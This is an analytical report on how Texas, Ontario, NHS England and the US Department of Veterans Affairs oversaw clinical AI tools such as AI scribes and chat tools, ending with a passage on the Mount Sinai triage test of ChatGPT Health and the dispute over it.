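The company also objected to the state's press release. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and concerned only how it reported hallucination rates. It added that there was no evidence of danger to the public and no industry standard for grading such errors. Pieces had a point about the release's tone, since the state did not identify any patient harmed by a summary. Its objection about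 safety is weaker, because hospitals would read a rate of severe hallucinations as a safety figure and the agreement requires the company to disclose risks of physical injury. The lack of an industry standard gave Pieces more reason to publish its definition alongside the rate.

The disclosure duty applies only if the company advertises a measurement, so a vendor can avoid it by calling its product "safe, secure and accurate" and giving no figure. MetroHealth (2025), a public hospital system in Ohio, used almost those words when it announced that it would adopt Pieces, and it gave no error rate. It did mention that the company had recently published a framework for reducing risk, which may have given buyers more to examine than the old percentage did. The agreement can also help hospitals that deal with other vendors. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) suggests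 using the agreement's terms as questions for any company selling AI.

### After the agreement

Much larger technology companies have also faced scrutiny under consumer-protection law. Texas had already relied on the same act in a 2022 suit against Google over face and voice data, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (2025), though that case concerned privacy, not accuracy. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations.

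Pieces grew despite the dispute. Eight days before the state's announcement, Pieces Technologies (2024) reported raising $25 million from investors that included Children's Health, a Texas hospital system that used its software. In September 2025 Smarter Technologies (2025), which sells automation software to hospitals, bought Pieces and turned its technology into SmarterNotes. Smarter Technologies promises notes that maximise both accuracy and revenue, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution*. US insurers often pay hospitals more for sicker patients, so a hospital testing SmarterNotes should check for exaggerated diagnoses as well as invented ones.

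## Ontario's purchase of AI scribes

Texas acted against Pieces after hospitals had bought its software. The government of Ontario, Canada, arranged the purchase of AI scribes itself, so it could test them before doctors used them. Its evaluators found errors in the notes from every vendor it later approved. The main account is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, a special report that Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, published in May 2026.

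The Ministry of Health started the scribe programme and paid part of its cost. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the competition to select vendors in consultation with the ministry, Ontario Health and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. Supply Ontario approved 20 vendors for a three-year arrangement that took effect on 27 April 2025, according to its *Tender-20123*. Doctors could still buy scribes from other companies. At the public launch that June, OntarioMD's chief medical officer called the vendor list "a curated selection", as Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025) reported.

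A scribe has a narrow job, but MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) reports that vendors increasingly build scribes on general-purpose language models and warns that this makes it easy to add more complex uses later. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting on health AI, shows that Canadian vendors have begun adding such uses, including billing support and "clinical co-pilot" functions. One participant noted that scribes generally fall outside Canada's medical device rules. Ontario's purchase was therefore probably the main official check on whether these products worked.

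### Two stages and 530 points

In the first stage, vendors attested that their scribes met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes. Vendors that attested to every requirement moved to the second stage, where evaluators scored them out of 530 points. A vendor needed 371 points (70%) for approval.

| Criterion | Maximum score | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
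| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Acceptance of Supply Ontario's contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Business, such as training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |
| Outside audit of security (SOC 2 Type 2) | 20 | 7 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
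| Total | 530 | 405 |

Vendors could earn points for their presence in Ontario, which covered local partnerships, experience in the province, ownership and the location of their headquarters. This was worth almost eight times as many points as the accuracy of their notes. Accepting the standard contract unchanged was worth more than twice as many points as producing perfect notes.

No criterion in this stage had a minimum score. A bidder with zero for accuracy, security controls and bias controls could still pass easily:

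530 − 20 − 63 − 10 = 437

If the bidder also scored zero for the outside audit and the threat and privacy assessments, it could still reach 407 points, above the pass mark of 371. A bidder with no presence in Ontario lost 159 of the 530 points, which left exactly 371, so it needed full marks on everything else to pass.

The approved vendors may not have had such extreme scores, but their averages show the same imbalance. The average approved vendor would still have passed with zero for accuracy, with 393 points, but would have failed without its points for presence in Ontario, with 269.

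Supply Ontario defended the weights by pointing to the mandatory requirements in the first stage. In principle, a strict pass-or-fail requirement can exclude a bad product however many points it earns elsewhere, but vendors met these requirements by attesting that they complied. The 20 points also slightly understate the role of accuracy, because the clinical-format score partly covered whether a vendor monitored and improved its notes. Local experience might help a scribe fit Ontario's clinics, but it is hard to see why it should count for so much more than accurate notes. The weights suggest that the province also wanted to support local companies, although the auditors do not give Supply Ontario's reasons.

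### The two simulated consultations

Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Vendors ran the recordings through their scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed whether the notes were accurate and complete.

Scribes from nine of the 20 approved vendors invented content. Some notes included a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Others stated "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recordings. A later reader could take that as the result of an examination and decide that the patient did not need another. OpenAI's Whisper has also invented text, but the auditors do not say whether the scribes' errors arose in the transcripts or in the summaries.

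Twelve vendors' scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. In total, 23 of the 40 notes lacked such details.

The evaluators recorded these errors before Supply Ontario approved the vendors. *Scaling Up* describes the testing as "subsequent", but the audit report says it was part of the purchase. Supply Ontario therefore had the evidence when it made its decision, whereas outsiders exposed the faults of the Epic sepsis model after hospitals had adopted it. The errors lowered the vendors' scores only slightly. The average approved vendor lost eight of the 20 points for accuracy, or 1.5% of the total score.

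Two recordings are far too few to measure how often a scribe makes mistakes. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a scribe that handles both without a serious error could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 78%, since at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of doing so ((1 − 0.78)² ≈ 0.05). The vendors' failures may also share a cause. One unclear drug name in a recording could explain all 12 wrong drugs, and several vendors may have built on the same underlying model.

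The evaluators compared the scribes' notes with the recordings, not with doctors' notes, so the results do not show that scribes make more errors than doctors. The auditors also did not measure harm to patients. The test preceded the April 2025 approvals, and the products have probably changed a good deal since. The test does show that these scribes could make serious errors in notes of ordinary conversations, which was reason enough to test them further before approving them.

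### Notes made out of sight

Supply Ontario did not require live demonstrations. Vendors generated the notes on their own and signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. The auditors raised this as a risk but did not accuse any vendor of doing it. If a scribe made a serious error in half of its attempts, the best of five attempts would be free of such errors 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Such selection would have made the scribes look better than they were, so it cannot explain the errors that the evaluators found.

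Live demonstrations would have been practical. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded non-profit, set up a national scribe programme at about the same time, and its advisers took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. At least seven of the vendors Infoway selected also appear on Ontario's list.

The security checks depended even more on what vendors said about themselves. Vendors had to provide security documents or a date by which they would have them. Eleven of the 20 submitted neither a SOC report nor either of the two accepted security certifications, and five did not submit the threat and privacy assessments. All 20 declared that they maintained the necessary documents. When a vendor did submit a SOC 2 report, evaluators checked whether it was on time and noted any exceptions, but did not check whether it covered the risks of AI. They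 also accepted vendors' word that patients' data stayed in Canada.

Supply Ontario nonetheless told buyers that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". A family doctor reading this would reasonably assume that every approved vendor had one. In February 2026, three months after the auditors finished their fieldwork, Supply Ontario's *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (2026) still advertised a "safe, secure, and vetted tool" to clinicians.

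An official list can still protect patients, since some doctors will use scribes whether or not a government approves any. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded a discussion of patients and sent the notes to current and former staff. Even a list with weak checks might have prevented that breach by steering staff to a product with some contractual duties. But approval also gives doctors a reason to skip their own checks, so it can make matters worse if they overestimate what it guarantees.

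### What Supply Ontario agreed to change

The Auditor General of Ontario made five recommendations on scribes to Supply Ontario. The agency agreed with four and partly agreed with one, but in some of its replies it committed to very little.

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy | Disagreed |
| Set minimum scores for these criteria | Will do so in future AI purchases |
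| Make users confirm that they have reviewed each note | Will study with vendors whether this is feasible |
| Obtain outside security reports every year | Has put annual SOC 2 reports into all current scribe contracts |
| Require evidence of bias testing | Will do so in future AI purchases |
| Require live demonstrations | Will consider them |

The first two rows belong to the one recommendation that the agency accepted only in part. Its refusal to change the weights may not matter much if it sets the minimum scores high enough. A minimum of 70% for accuracy, the same as the overall pass mark, would have required 14 points out of 20, while approved vendors scored 12 on average.

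In July 2026 two Ontario family doctors who use scribes, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, discussed the audit in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*. They argued that the agency's reliance on what vendors reported about themselves was more important than the invented text. They cited a journalistic investigation that found one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who did not exist. They also pointed out that Supply Ontario's next large health purchase is a records system for family doctors across the province, where the same weakness could affect far more data.

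Ontario's published changes since May 2026 are modest. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that the government told the auditors it had acted on some of the recommendations. The auditors will check progress after two years and again after five. Supply Ontario had already invited new vendors to apply in January (Supply Ontario, 2026). The agency's promises mostly concern future purchases, and the existing arrangement runs until April 2028, so many doctors could be using scribes approved under the old scoring for some time.

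### Review by doctors

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for public procurement, replied that "doctors make any final decisions on prescribing medications", according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*. He stressed that the errors occurred in testing, not in real use, and said scribes save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week.

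The evaluators found these errors in a test, as Crawford said, but the vendors passed, and doctors then began using their products. His other argument assumes that doctors catch the errors. A doctor can prescribe the right drug and still file a note that names the wrong one. Another doctor who reads the note six months later will base the final decision on a false record.

OntarioMD told doctors in its guidelines to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. Spence told reporters that she had noticed her own doctor using a scribe and had asked for the notes to be checked, which few patients would know to do.

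The compulsory sign-off that the auditors recommended would stop unreviewed drafts from entering the record by accident and would show who had approved each note. But a doctor can click a button without reading the text, so sign-off would be weak evidence that the review had caught any errors.

Review does catch some errors. Doctors in the UCLA trial noticed significant inaccuracies in their notes, although nobody counted the ones they missed.

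Omissions are harder to catch, because a note with a missing detail may look normal. They were also the most common fault in Ontario's test. Supply Ontario requires scribes to warn the user if they fail to process part of a conversation, but this does not help when a scribe processes a remark about suicidal thoughts and then leaves it out of the summary. The evaluators were looking for errors and could compare each note with a recording, whereas a doctor in a clinic usually has to check the note from memory while another patient waits.

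Careful review also uses up some of the time a scribe saves. If a doctor with 100 visits a week saves five hours, that is three minutes per visit, and one extra minute of checking per note would cut that by a third. Doctors and clinics therefore have a reason to keep reviews short, particularly after a scribe has produced several weeks of good notes.

Even a fairly effective review can leave many errors when doctors use scribes on a large scale:

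errors left in records = notes × error rate × (1 − share of errors that doctors catch)

Infoway's national programme has covered about 1.2 million patient encounters a month. If 1% of the notes named a wrong drug and doctors caught 95% of those errors, 600 wrong notes would enter patients' records each month. Both percentages are assumptions, and neither can be estimated from the Ontario test. An independent evaluation of the programme found that about 90% of clinicians considered their scribe valuable and about 80% reported a significant reduction in mental load. These benefits are substantial, but the findings do not show how accurate the notes are.

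Ontario's rules make it harder to measure how well doctors catch scribes' errors. Supply Ontario states that a scribe should destroy its summary notes and related personal information once the doctor has reviewed and uploaded the note. Unless patients agree to let a clinic keep a sample, this removes the evidence of what the doctor corrected or missed.

*Patients should say no to AI "scribes" in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026) argues that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy and that patients should refuse the technology. The first point is correct, but the advice to refuse seems too strong without a comparison with doctors' own notes, which also contain errors. Refusing may also be difficult. A participant in the C.D. Howe Institute meeting said a doctor would not see a patient who had asked for the scribe to be left off.

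### NHS England's rules

The Ontario auditors cited England as an example of stricter rules. NHS England, which leads the public health service there, released its first guidance on AI scribes on 27 April 2025, the same day Ontario's arrangement took effect. Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* explains that the guidance treated a scribe as a medical device if the tool produced summaries for a medical purpose. In June NHS England set class I, the lowest risk class, as the minimum for any scribe that summarises consultations, according to SSLMCs, a group of committees representing family doctors.

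The Auditor General of Ontario described products registered in class I as "assessed for safety and compliance". That overstates what registration involves, because manufacturers in this class declare their own compliance. England's registration rule therefore had much the same weakness as the first stage of Ontario's purchase.

England's other rules were more demanding. The supplier must prepare a clinical safety case, which sets out the product's hazards and how the supplier controls them. The hospital or practice must then prepare its own safety case and assess the risks to patients' data. Under the current version, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, organisations should also audit notes regularly, confirm that the scribe works for people with different accents, and collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Pilots may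 last at most four months, and suppliers must still follow the rules during them. The guidance lists automation bias as a risk, meaning that doctors may trust the scribe's output and miss errors.

Compliance was poor at first. In June 2025, NHS England wrote to health organisations telling them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet its standards, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*. It warned in the letter that non-compliant tools were "still being widely used in clinical practice", as quoted in Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. Seven months later, Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), advice from a committee of family doctors, said many suppliers approaching practices had still not shown that they complied.

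The underlying problem may be a lack of enforcement. HSSIB, which investigates safety in England's health service, examined electronic prescribing and found no national oversight or enforcement of the legally required standards for digital clinical safety. Scribes come under the same kind of standards, so a supplier or hospital that neglects its safety case may face no consequences until something goes wrong.

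According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*, NHS England published a registry of scribe suppliers in January 2026, and suppliers originally needed class I status and a current NHS technology assessment to be listed. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England carries out only "preliminary completion checks" and endorses none of them. The registry still improves on Ontario's list in one respect, by giving NHS buyers the documents behind each supplier's claims, including evidence of benefit in the care setting where the buyers plan to use the product.

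The class I requirement lasted only until 29 July 2026, eleven weeks after the Ontario audit appeared. On that date the MHRA stated that scribes are not medical devices if their makers intend them only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. In one of its examples, a scribe that only summarises is exempt, but an identical product is a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

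The industry group techUK welcomed the clarity in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that a scribe does more than record, because it also selects which information is important enough to keep. The college also expects that more of the responsibility for errors will fall on clinicians and hospitals. The results from Ontario support the first objection, since a summary that leaves out a patient's mental illness could easily affect the next doctor's decision.

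Losing registration may matter little, because manufacturers declared their own compliance. It matters more that makers of exempt scribes no longer have a device manufacturer's legal duty to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator. The safety-case requirements still apply to them.

England now also relies heavily on doctors to review scribes' notes. NHS England and the MHRA wrote in a joint letter to health organisations, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that users remain responsible for checking anything a scribe produces before relying on it for care. Yet a reminder to check the note is a warning, and the MHRA describes warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction. It tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design first.

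HSSIB opened an investigation into hospitals' use of scribes in August 2026. According to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026), HSSIB found that adoption was accelerating "while the safety implications are not fully understood". It also saw signs that the channels for reporting AI-related incidents were too immature to be relied on to identify new risks.

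## General chat tools in US veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest health system, let staff use two general chat tools with patients' information without requiring a test of how well the tools wrote clinical notes. Ontario did test AI scribes before approving them, although the results barely affected its choice. The VA's tools were VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Neither was designed for clinical use, so they are clearer examples of general-purpose products in medicine than Watson for Oncology or the Epic sepsis model.

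The department's watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), began a national review in October 2025 and issued a warning memorandum in January, before the review was finished. The memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (VA OIG, 2026), reported that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. Two small teams, one with three staff, ran the health system's AI work through an informal collaboration. The teams had made the chat tools available for clinical use without coordinating with the department's National Center for Patient Safety.

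The VA OIG published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), on 11 June. The inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. They did not measure errors in notes or identify any patient harmed by a chat tool. The review is therefore good evidence of a gap in oversight, but it cannot show how often the tools made errors.

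### How office tools entered clinical work

According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the VA's public list of its AI projects described VA GPT as a tool for administrative tasks with more than 95,000 users. Copilot Chat opened to all staff in July 2025, and by September they could use it inside Outlook. The VA Library Network's *Intro to genAI and Prompt Engineering* (2025), a set of training slides, lists both tools as "approved" for sensitive patient data. The features described under that heading concern privacy, such as a secure log-in, but a doctor could easily take "approved" to mean that the tools had been checked for medical work. Most of the examples in the slides were office tasks, such as drafting a performance review, and the librarians told staff to check the output for errors.

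Other parts of the department did encourage clinical use. The two AI teams gave regular presentations on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for using VA GPT to write clinical notes. But the department's guidance on appropriate clinical use of VA GPT was still a draft when the inspectors cited it. One AI leader told them that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions". Clinical use grew through many small steps, none of which required anyone to decide that the tools were fit for it.

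To write a note, a clinician pastes clinical information, such as a visit transcript, into the chatbot and adds an instruction, called a prompt. The clinician can then copy the result into the patient's record. Two employees built an app where colleagues could share their prompts. VA OIG examined the 135 prompts in it and classed 79 as clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes.

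People chose to share these prompts, so the sample does not show that 59% of all use was clinical. One shared prompt might produce thousands of notes and another none. The department had no way to measure clinical use, so the inspectors could report only the activity on two online forums about AI, which had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a blog post, suggests that some news outlets added these figures together and reported more than 15,000 chatbot users. The two groups may overlap, and someone who reads a forum may never use the tool in patient care.

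Nobody at the centre reviewed the prompts or what the tools produced from them. Prompts can greatly affect accuracy, as Asgari and colleagues found when they tried different instructions with GPT-4, but a clinician who borrowed a poor prompt from the app would have had no warning. VA GPT had no information from after October 2023, and neither tool could search the web during the review, so a question about a newer drug could easily have produced an outdated answer. VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

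### The "high-impact" category

US device law exempts much of the software that supports clinicians, so the federal rules on agencies' own use of AI were probably the main check available. Vought (2025) set out these rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, as director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A use of AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, among other things, people's health and safety. AI is presumed to be high-impact when it serves as such a basis for diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. A use can qualify even if a person oversees the decision.

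For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. It must also offer affected people a review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were doing this, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

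VA applied the category to Ambient AI Scribe, its dedicated note-taking tool, but not to the chat tools. The scribe's pilot began in October 2025 at 10 medical centres, according to ExecutiveBiz. According to a vendor's account in Becker's Hospital Review, *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*, clinicians can flag problems in the scribe's notes and a national VA team audits a sample.

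| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Drafting notes from recorded visits | General office work |
| Used for clinical notes | Yes | Yes |
| Classed as high-impact | Yes | No |
| Testing before deployment | Required | Not required |
| Availability in late 2025 | Pilot at 10 medical centres | All staff |
| Checks on output | User feedback and a central audit | Left to each user |

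VA classes the public chatbot on its website as high-impact, according to Air Force Times. It is hard to see why a tool that answers veterans' questions needs more testing than one that helps write their medical records. The department could argue that a draft note is not a principal basis for any decision, because the clinician has already seen the patient and reviews the text. Vought's rules do allow for AI that works in a sensitive area without meeting the definition of high-impact, and a chat user has the source text at hand to compare with the draft. But the argument about clinician review would also exempt the scribe, because clinicians review its notes too.

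A more likely explanation is that agencies classify AI by "use case", so someone has to notice a new use before the agency can classify it. VA GPT looks low-risk if its purpose is administrative. A doctor can turn it into a scribe by writing a prompt, with no purchase or software release to make the agency reconsider the risk. Vought lists AI that is "inappropriately repurposed in a context for which it was not intended" among the sources of risk. But the requirement to reassess a system after a major change of purpose is part of the impact assessment, which agencies must complete only for uses they already class as high-impact.

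The reporting rules make such a use easier to miss. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common uses collectively, including first drafts of documents and summaries of long reports. Agencies must still report high-impact uses individually, but they can do so only if they recognise that a particular "first draft" is a medical note. They have to answer questions about testing only for high-impact uses in full deployment.

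VA used the high-impact label often, applying it to 215 of its 367 listed AI uses, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). In September 2025, Charles Worthington, then VA's chief AI officer, told Congress that VA thoroughly reviewed each AI use case, as recorded in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025). VA may have thoroughly reviewed every use on the list and still missed the notes that doctors were writing with a chatbot.

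### The comparison with search engines

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. The comparison is fair for some questions. A doctor who has forgotten the name of a pain scale can ask a chatbot or a search engine and recognise the right answer, and few people would expect a hospital to run a trial before allowing that.

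VA OIG called the search-engine analogy flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool turns its sources into new text. At the time of the review, the tools could not search the web or link to pages. A search engine user can open a result and see who wrote it, but a doctor can find an omission in a summary of a long record only by reading the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Search results also normally stay out of the patient's file, whereas a drafted note goes into it and other clinicians rely on it. Of the 79 clinical prompts, 73 were for notes or summaries, so the analogy fails for most of the clinical uses that the inspectors could see.

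The appeal to users' responsibility has a similar weakness. After the January memorandum, Nextgov/FCW quoted an official who called AI no more than a "support tool" and said that VA's staff always make the decisions about care. But VA relied on the user for almost everything with the chat tools, while it treated human review as one of several safeguards for the scribe.

Individual users also struggle to detect rare faults. Suppose a shared prompt drops a drug allergy from one note in 200. A doctor who uses it for 100 notes a week would encounter the fault about once every two weeks, and might overlook it or reasonably take it for a one-off. A central team that checked 2,000 of the prompt's notes would expect to find ten cases and could withdraw the prompt.

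The inspectors used Copilot Chat in their own review to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used standard prompts that they had evaluated and put through peer review, then checked the output against the source material. General tools can evidently be used for serious work with some care. VA had given its clinicians tips on prompting but no comparable procedure.

### Notes that nobody can trace

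Text that a doctor copies from a chat window into a record looks the same as text the doctor typed. VA had no process for labelling the copied text and no way to identify it later.

Suppose a patient receives the wrong dose because a note misstated it. An investigator can see the note and the name of the doctor who signed it, but not whether the doctor mistyped the dose or the chatbot changed it. If the error came from a shared prompt, other notes may contain the same mistake, and the department cannot search for them. It also cannot calculate the most basic measure of safety:

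error rate = AI-written notes with a serious error / all AI-written notes

Without labels, nobody can determine either number or compare these notes with notes that doctors wrote unaided to see whether the chat tools make records better or worse.

Notes drafted by the scribe should be easier to label. A government notice quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech* describes a link to the health record that avoids copying and pasting, and software with such a link could mark each note's origin automatically. Because doctors edit the drafts, an investigator would need the original draft as well as the label to tell the tool's mistakes from the doctor's.

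VA shares a reporting system for medical errors and near misses with the Defense Health Agency, and staff submit about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched the system for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence of safety because the system had no category for AI, and a safety manager might file a wrong dose as a medication error without knowing that a chatbot had drafted the note. If chatbot errors had contributed to 100 reported incidents, and each report had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, a search would still find nothing 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The 1% is an assumption, but the real chance may well be low because notes drafted by a chatbot were not labeled as such.

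The patient safety centre had seen part of the problem, and in 2025 it asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the system's list of causes, but no formal decision followed. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors, "It’s very tricky. We don’t have the best answer yet."

### Pressure from inside the government

VA built one of the chat tools itself, and neither of the inspector general's documents describes a vendor pushing the tools into clinics. The department's leaders wanted fast adoption. Worthington told Congress that VA would "aggressively deploy" AI while keeping strong controls. Before he spoke, Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, had responded to much the same ambition by saying she was not convinced that VA was ready.

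Federal policy added to the pressure. Vought told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that held back innovation. One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* also links the policy to the gap in oversight. But Vought's rules require "trained and accountable agency officials" to assess and accept the risk of each use, and a nurse using a chat tool is not in that position. The policy helps explain why VA moved quickly, but it did not require the department to leave the risk to individual users.

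VA also measured success in ways that favoured speed. *Building the Future* (2025), the Department of Veterans Affairs' AI strategy, reports that VA GPT saved each user about 10 hours a month at a cost of $1.25. Users estimated the time savings themselves, and the other headline result was job satisfaction. Neither result shows whether notes written with the tool are accurate, for example whether they name the right drug.

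Vendor pressure explains at most part of why VA adopted general chat tools. Microsoft presumably gained from having Copilot Chat available to every VA employee, but VA's own strategy was to buy general tools by default where they met its needs, instead of building specialized ones. That strategy favors companies that sell one product for many tasks.

### The recommendations and VA's response

VA OIG made three recommendations to the under secretary for health, who agreed with the first in principle and with the other two in full:

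1. Review current use of the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible, and set out who is responsible for oversight and how to reduce the risks. VA promised guidance that will cover testing, monitoring and training, with penalties for inappropriate use.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should also apply to chat tools in clinical use. VA went further than this and promised guidance to ensure that general tools undergo performance tests and continuing checks when staff use them clinically.
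3. Build AI risks into existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report incidents. VA said that its patient safety centre was leading work to track AI incidents in the reporting system.

The January memorandum had already had some effect. VA gave the patient safety centre a place on a committee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the next version of the reporting system.

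VA set April 2027 as the target for all three recommendations, and its written response included no limit on clinical use in the meantime. If the promised penalties take effect before any labelling, doctors who fear punishment may not disclose that a chatbot wrote a note.

*VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reported in September that the department was seeking a contract for wider use of its dedicated AI scribe, and ExecutiveBiz describes plans to take it to more than 130 medical centres. Doctors who have the scribe may stop using chat tools for visit notes, but they could still use them to summarise patients' records.

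## ChatGPT Health and the dispute over its triage test

At the VA, a clinician read the chat tools' output before it could affect a patient. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, gives health information directly to the public, so no professional is there to correct it if it tells someone with a dangerous illness to wait.

In February 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than they required. OpenAI and several outside researchers objected that the test did not resemble real use. The 52% figure is based on only two medical scenarios, but the critics' own experiments do not show that the product was safe.

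### What OpenAI launched

ChatGPT Health began as a separate space inside ChatGPT. Users could connect their medical records, Apple Health data and apps such as MyFitnessPal, then ask about a test result, an upcoming appointment or the choice between two insurance plans. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and would support medical care, not replace it.

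OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health to a small group of users from a waitlist. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were not eligible, and users could connect medical records only in the United States. The company expected to open it to all users on the web and Apple's mobile devices within weeks.

Over two years, more than 260 doctors, who between them had practised in 60 countries, commented on OpenAI's model outputs more than 600,000 times. OpenAI also evaluated the model behind the product on HealthBench, its own benchmark, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors. This went well beyond a licensing-exam score, but OpenAI gave no accuracy figures at the launch and described no study of patients using the product.

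The disclaimer also fits poorly with part of the product's purpose. OpenAI said the doctors' feedback had shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is a form of triage.

### The Mount Sinai test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 medical scenarios from 21 fields. The researchers wrote each scenario in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs, for a total of 60 cases. They started testing two days after the launch and finished on 11 January.

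They then varied four details in every case: the patient's race (Black or white), sex, whether the patient passed on a misleading comment about the symptoms, such as a friend's reassurance, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance. Each detail had two options, which made 16 versions of each of the 60 cases and 960 responses in total. Three doctors independently used published guidelines to decide how urgent each case was, and they agreed closely.

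In half of the cases the doctors accepted only one level of urgency. ChatGPT Health did well on the middle levels and badly at both ends:

| Correct advice | Written cases | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | 65% | n/a |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
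| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48% | n/a | 52% |

ChatGPT Health's errors in mild cases were mostly harmless. When the right advice was to stay at home, it usually suggested a scheduled visit to a doctor, and it never recommended going to an emergency department. It was too cautious in 95% of responses when it had only symptoms and history, but in only 34% when it also had findings such as a negative test for strep throat. Few people at home have such results, so many users with minor complaints would probably have been told to see a doctor.

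In the other half of the cases, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. Only 3 of the 480 responses to these cases recommended less urgent care than the doctors considered safe. But when the doctors accepted either an emergency visit or a doctor's appointment within 24–48 hours, ChatGPT Health recommended the appointment 73% of the time.

### The two emergencies behind the 52%

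The 52% comes from 33 of 64 responses. Those 64 responses came from four written cases, which were two versions each of only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. In ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes acids build up in the blood, and it can kill within days or even hours. The researchers later added four textbook emergencies, and the study's supplementary tables give the results for each scenario:

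| Scenario | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only | Under-triaged, with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
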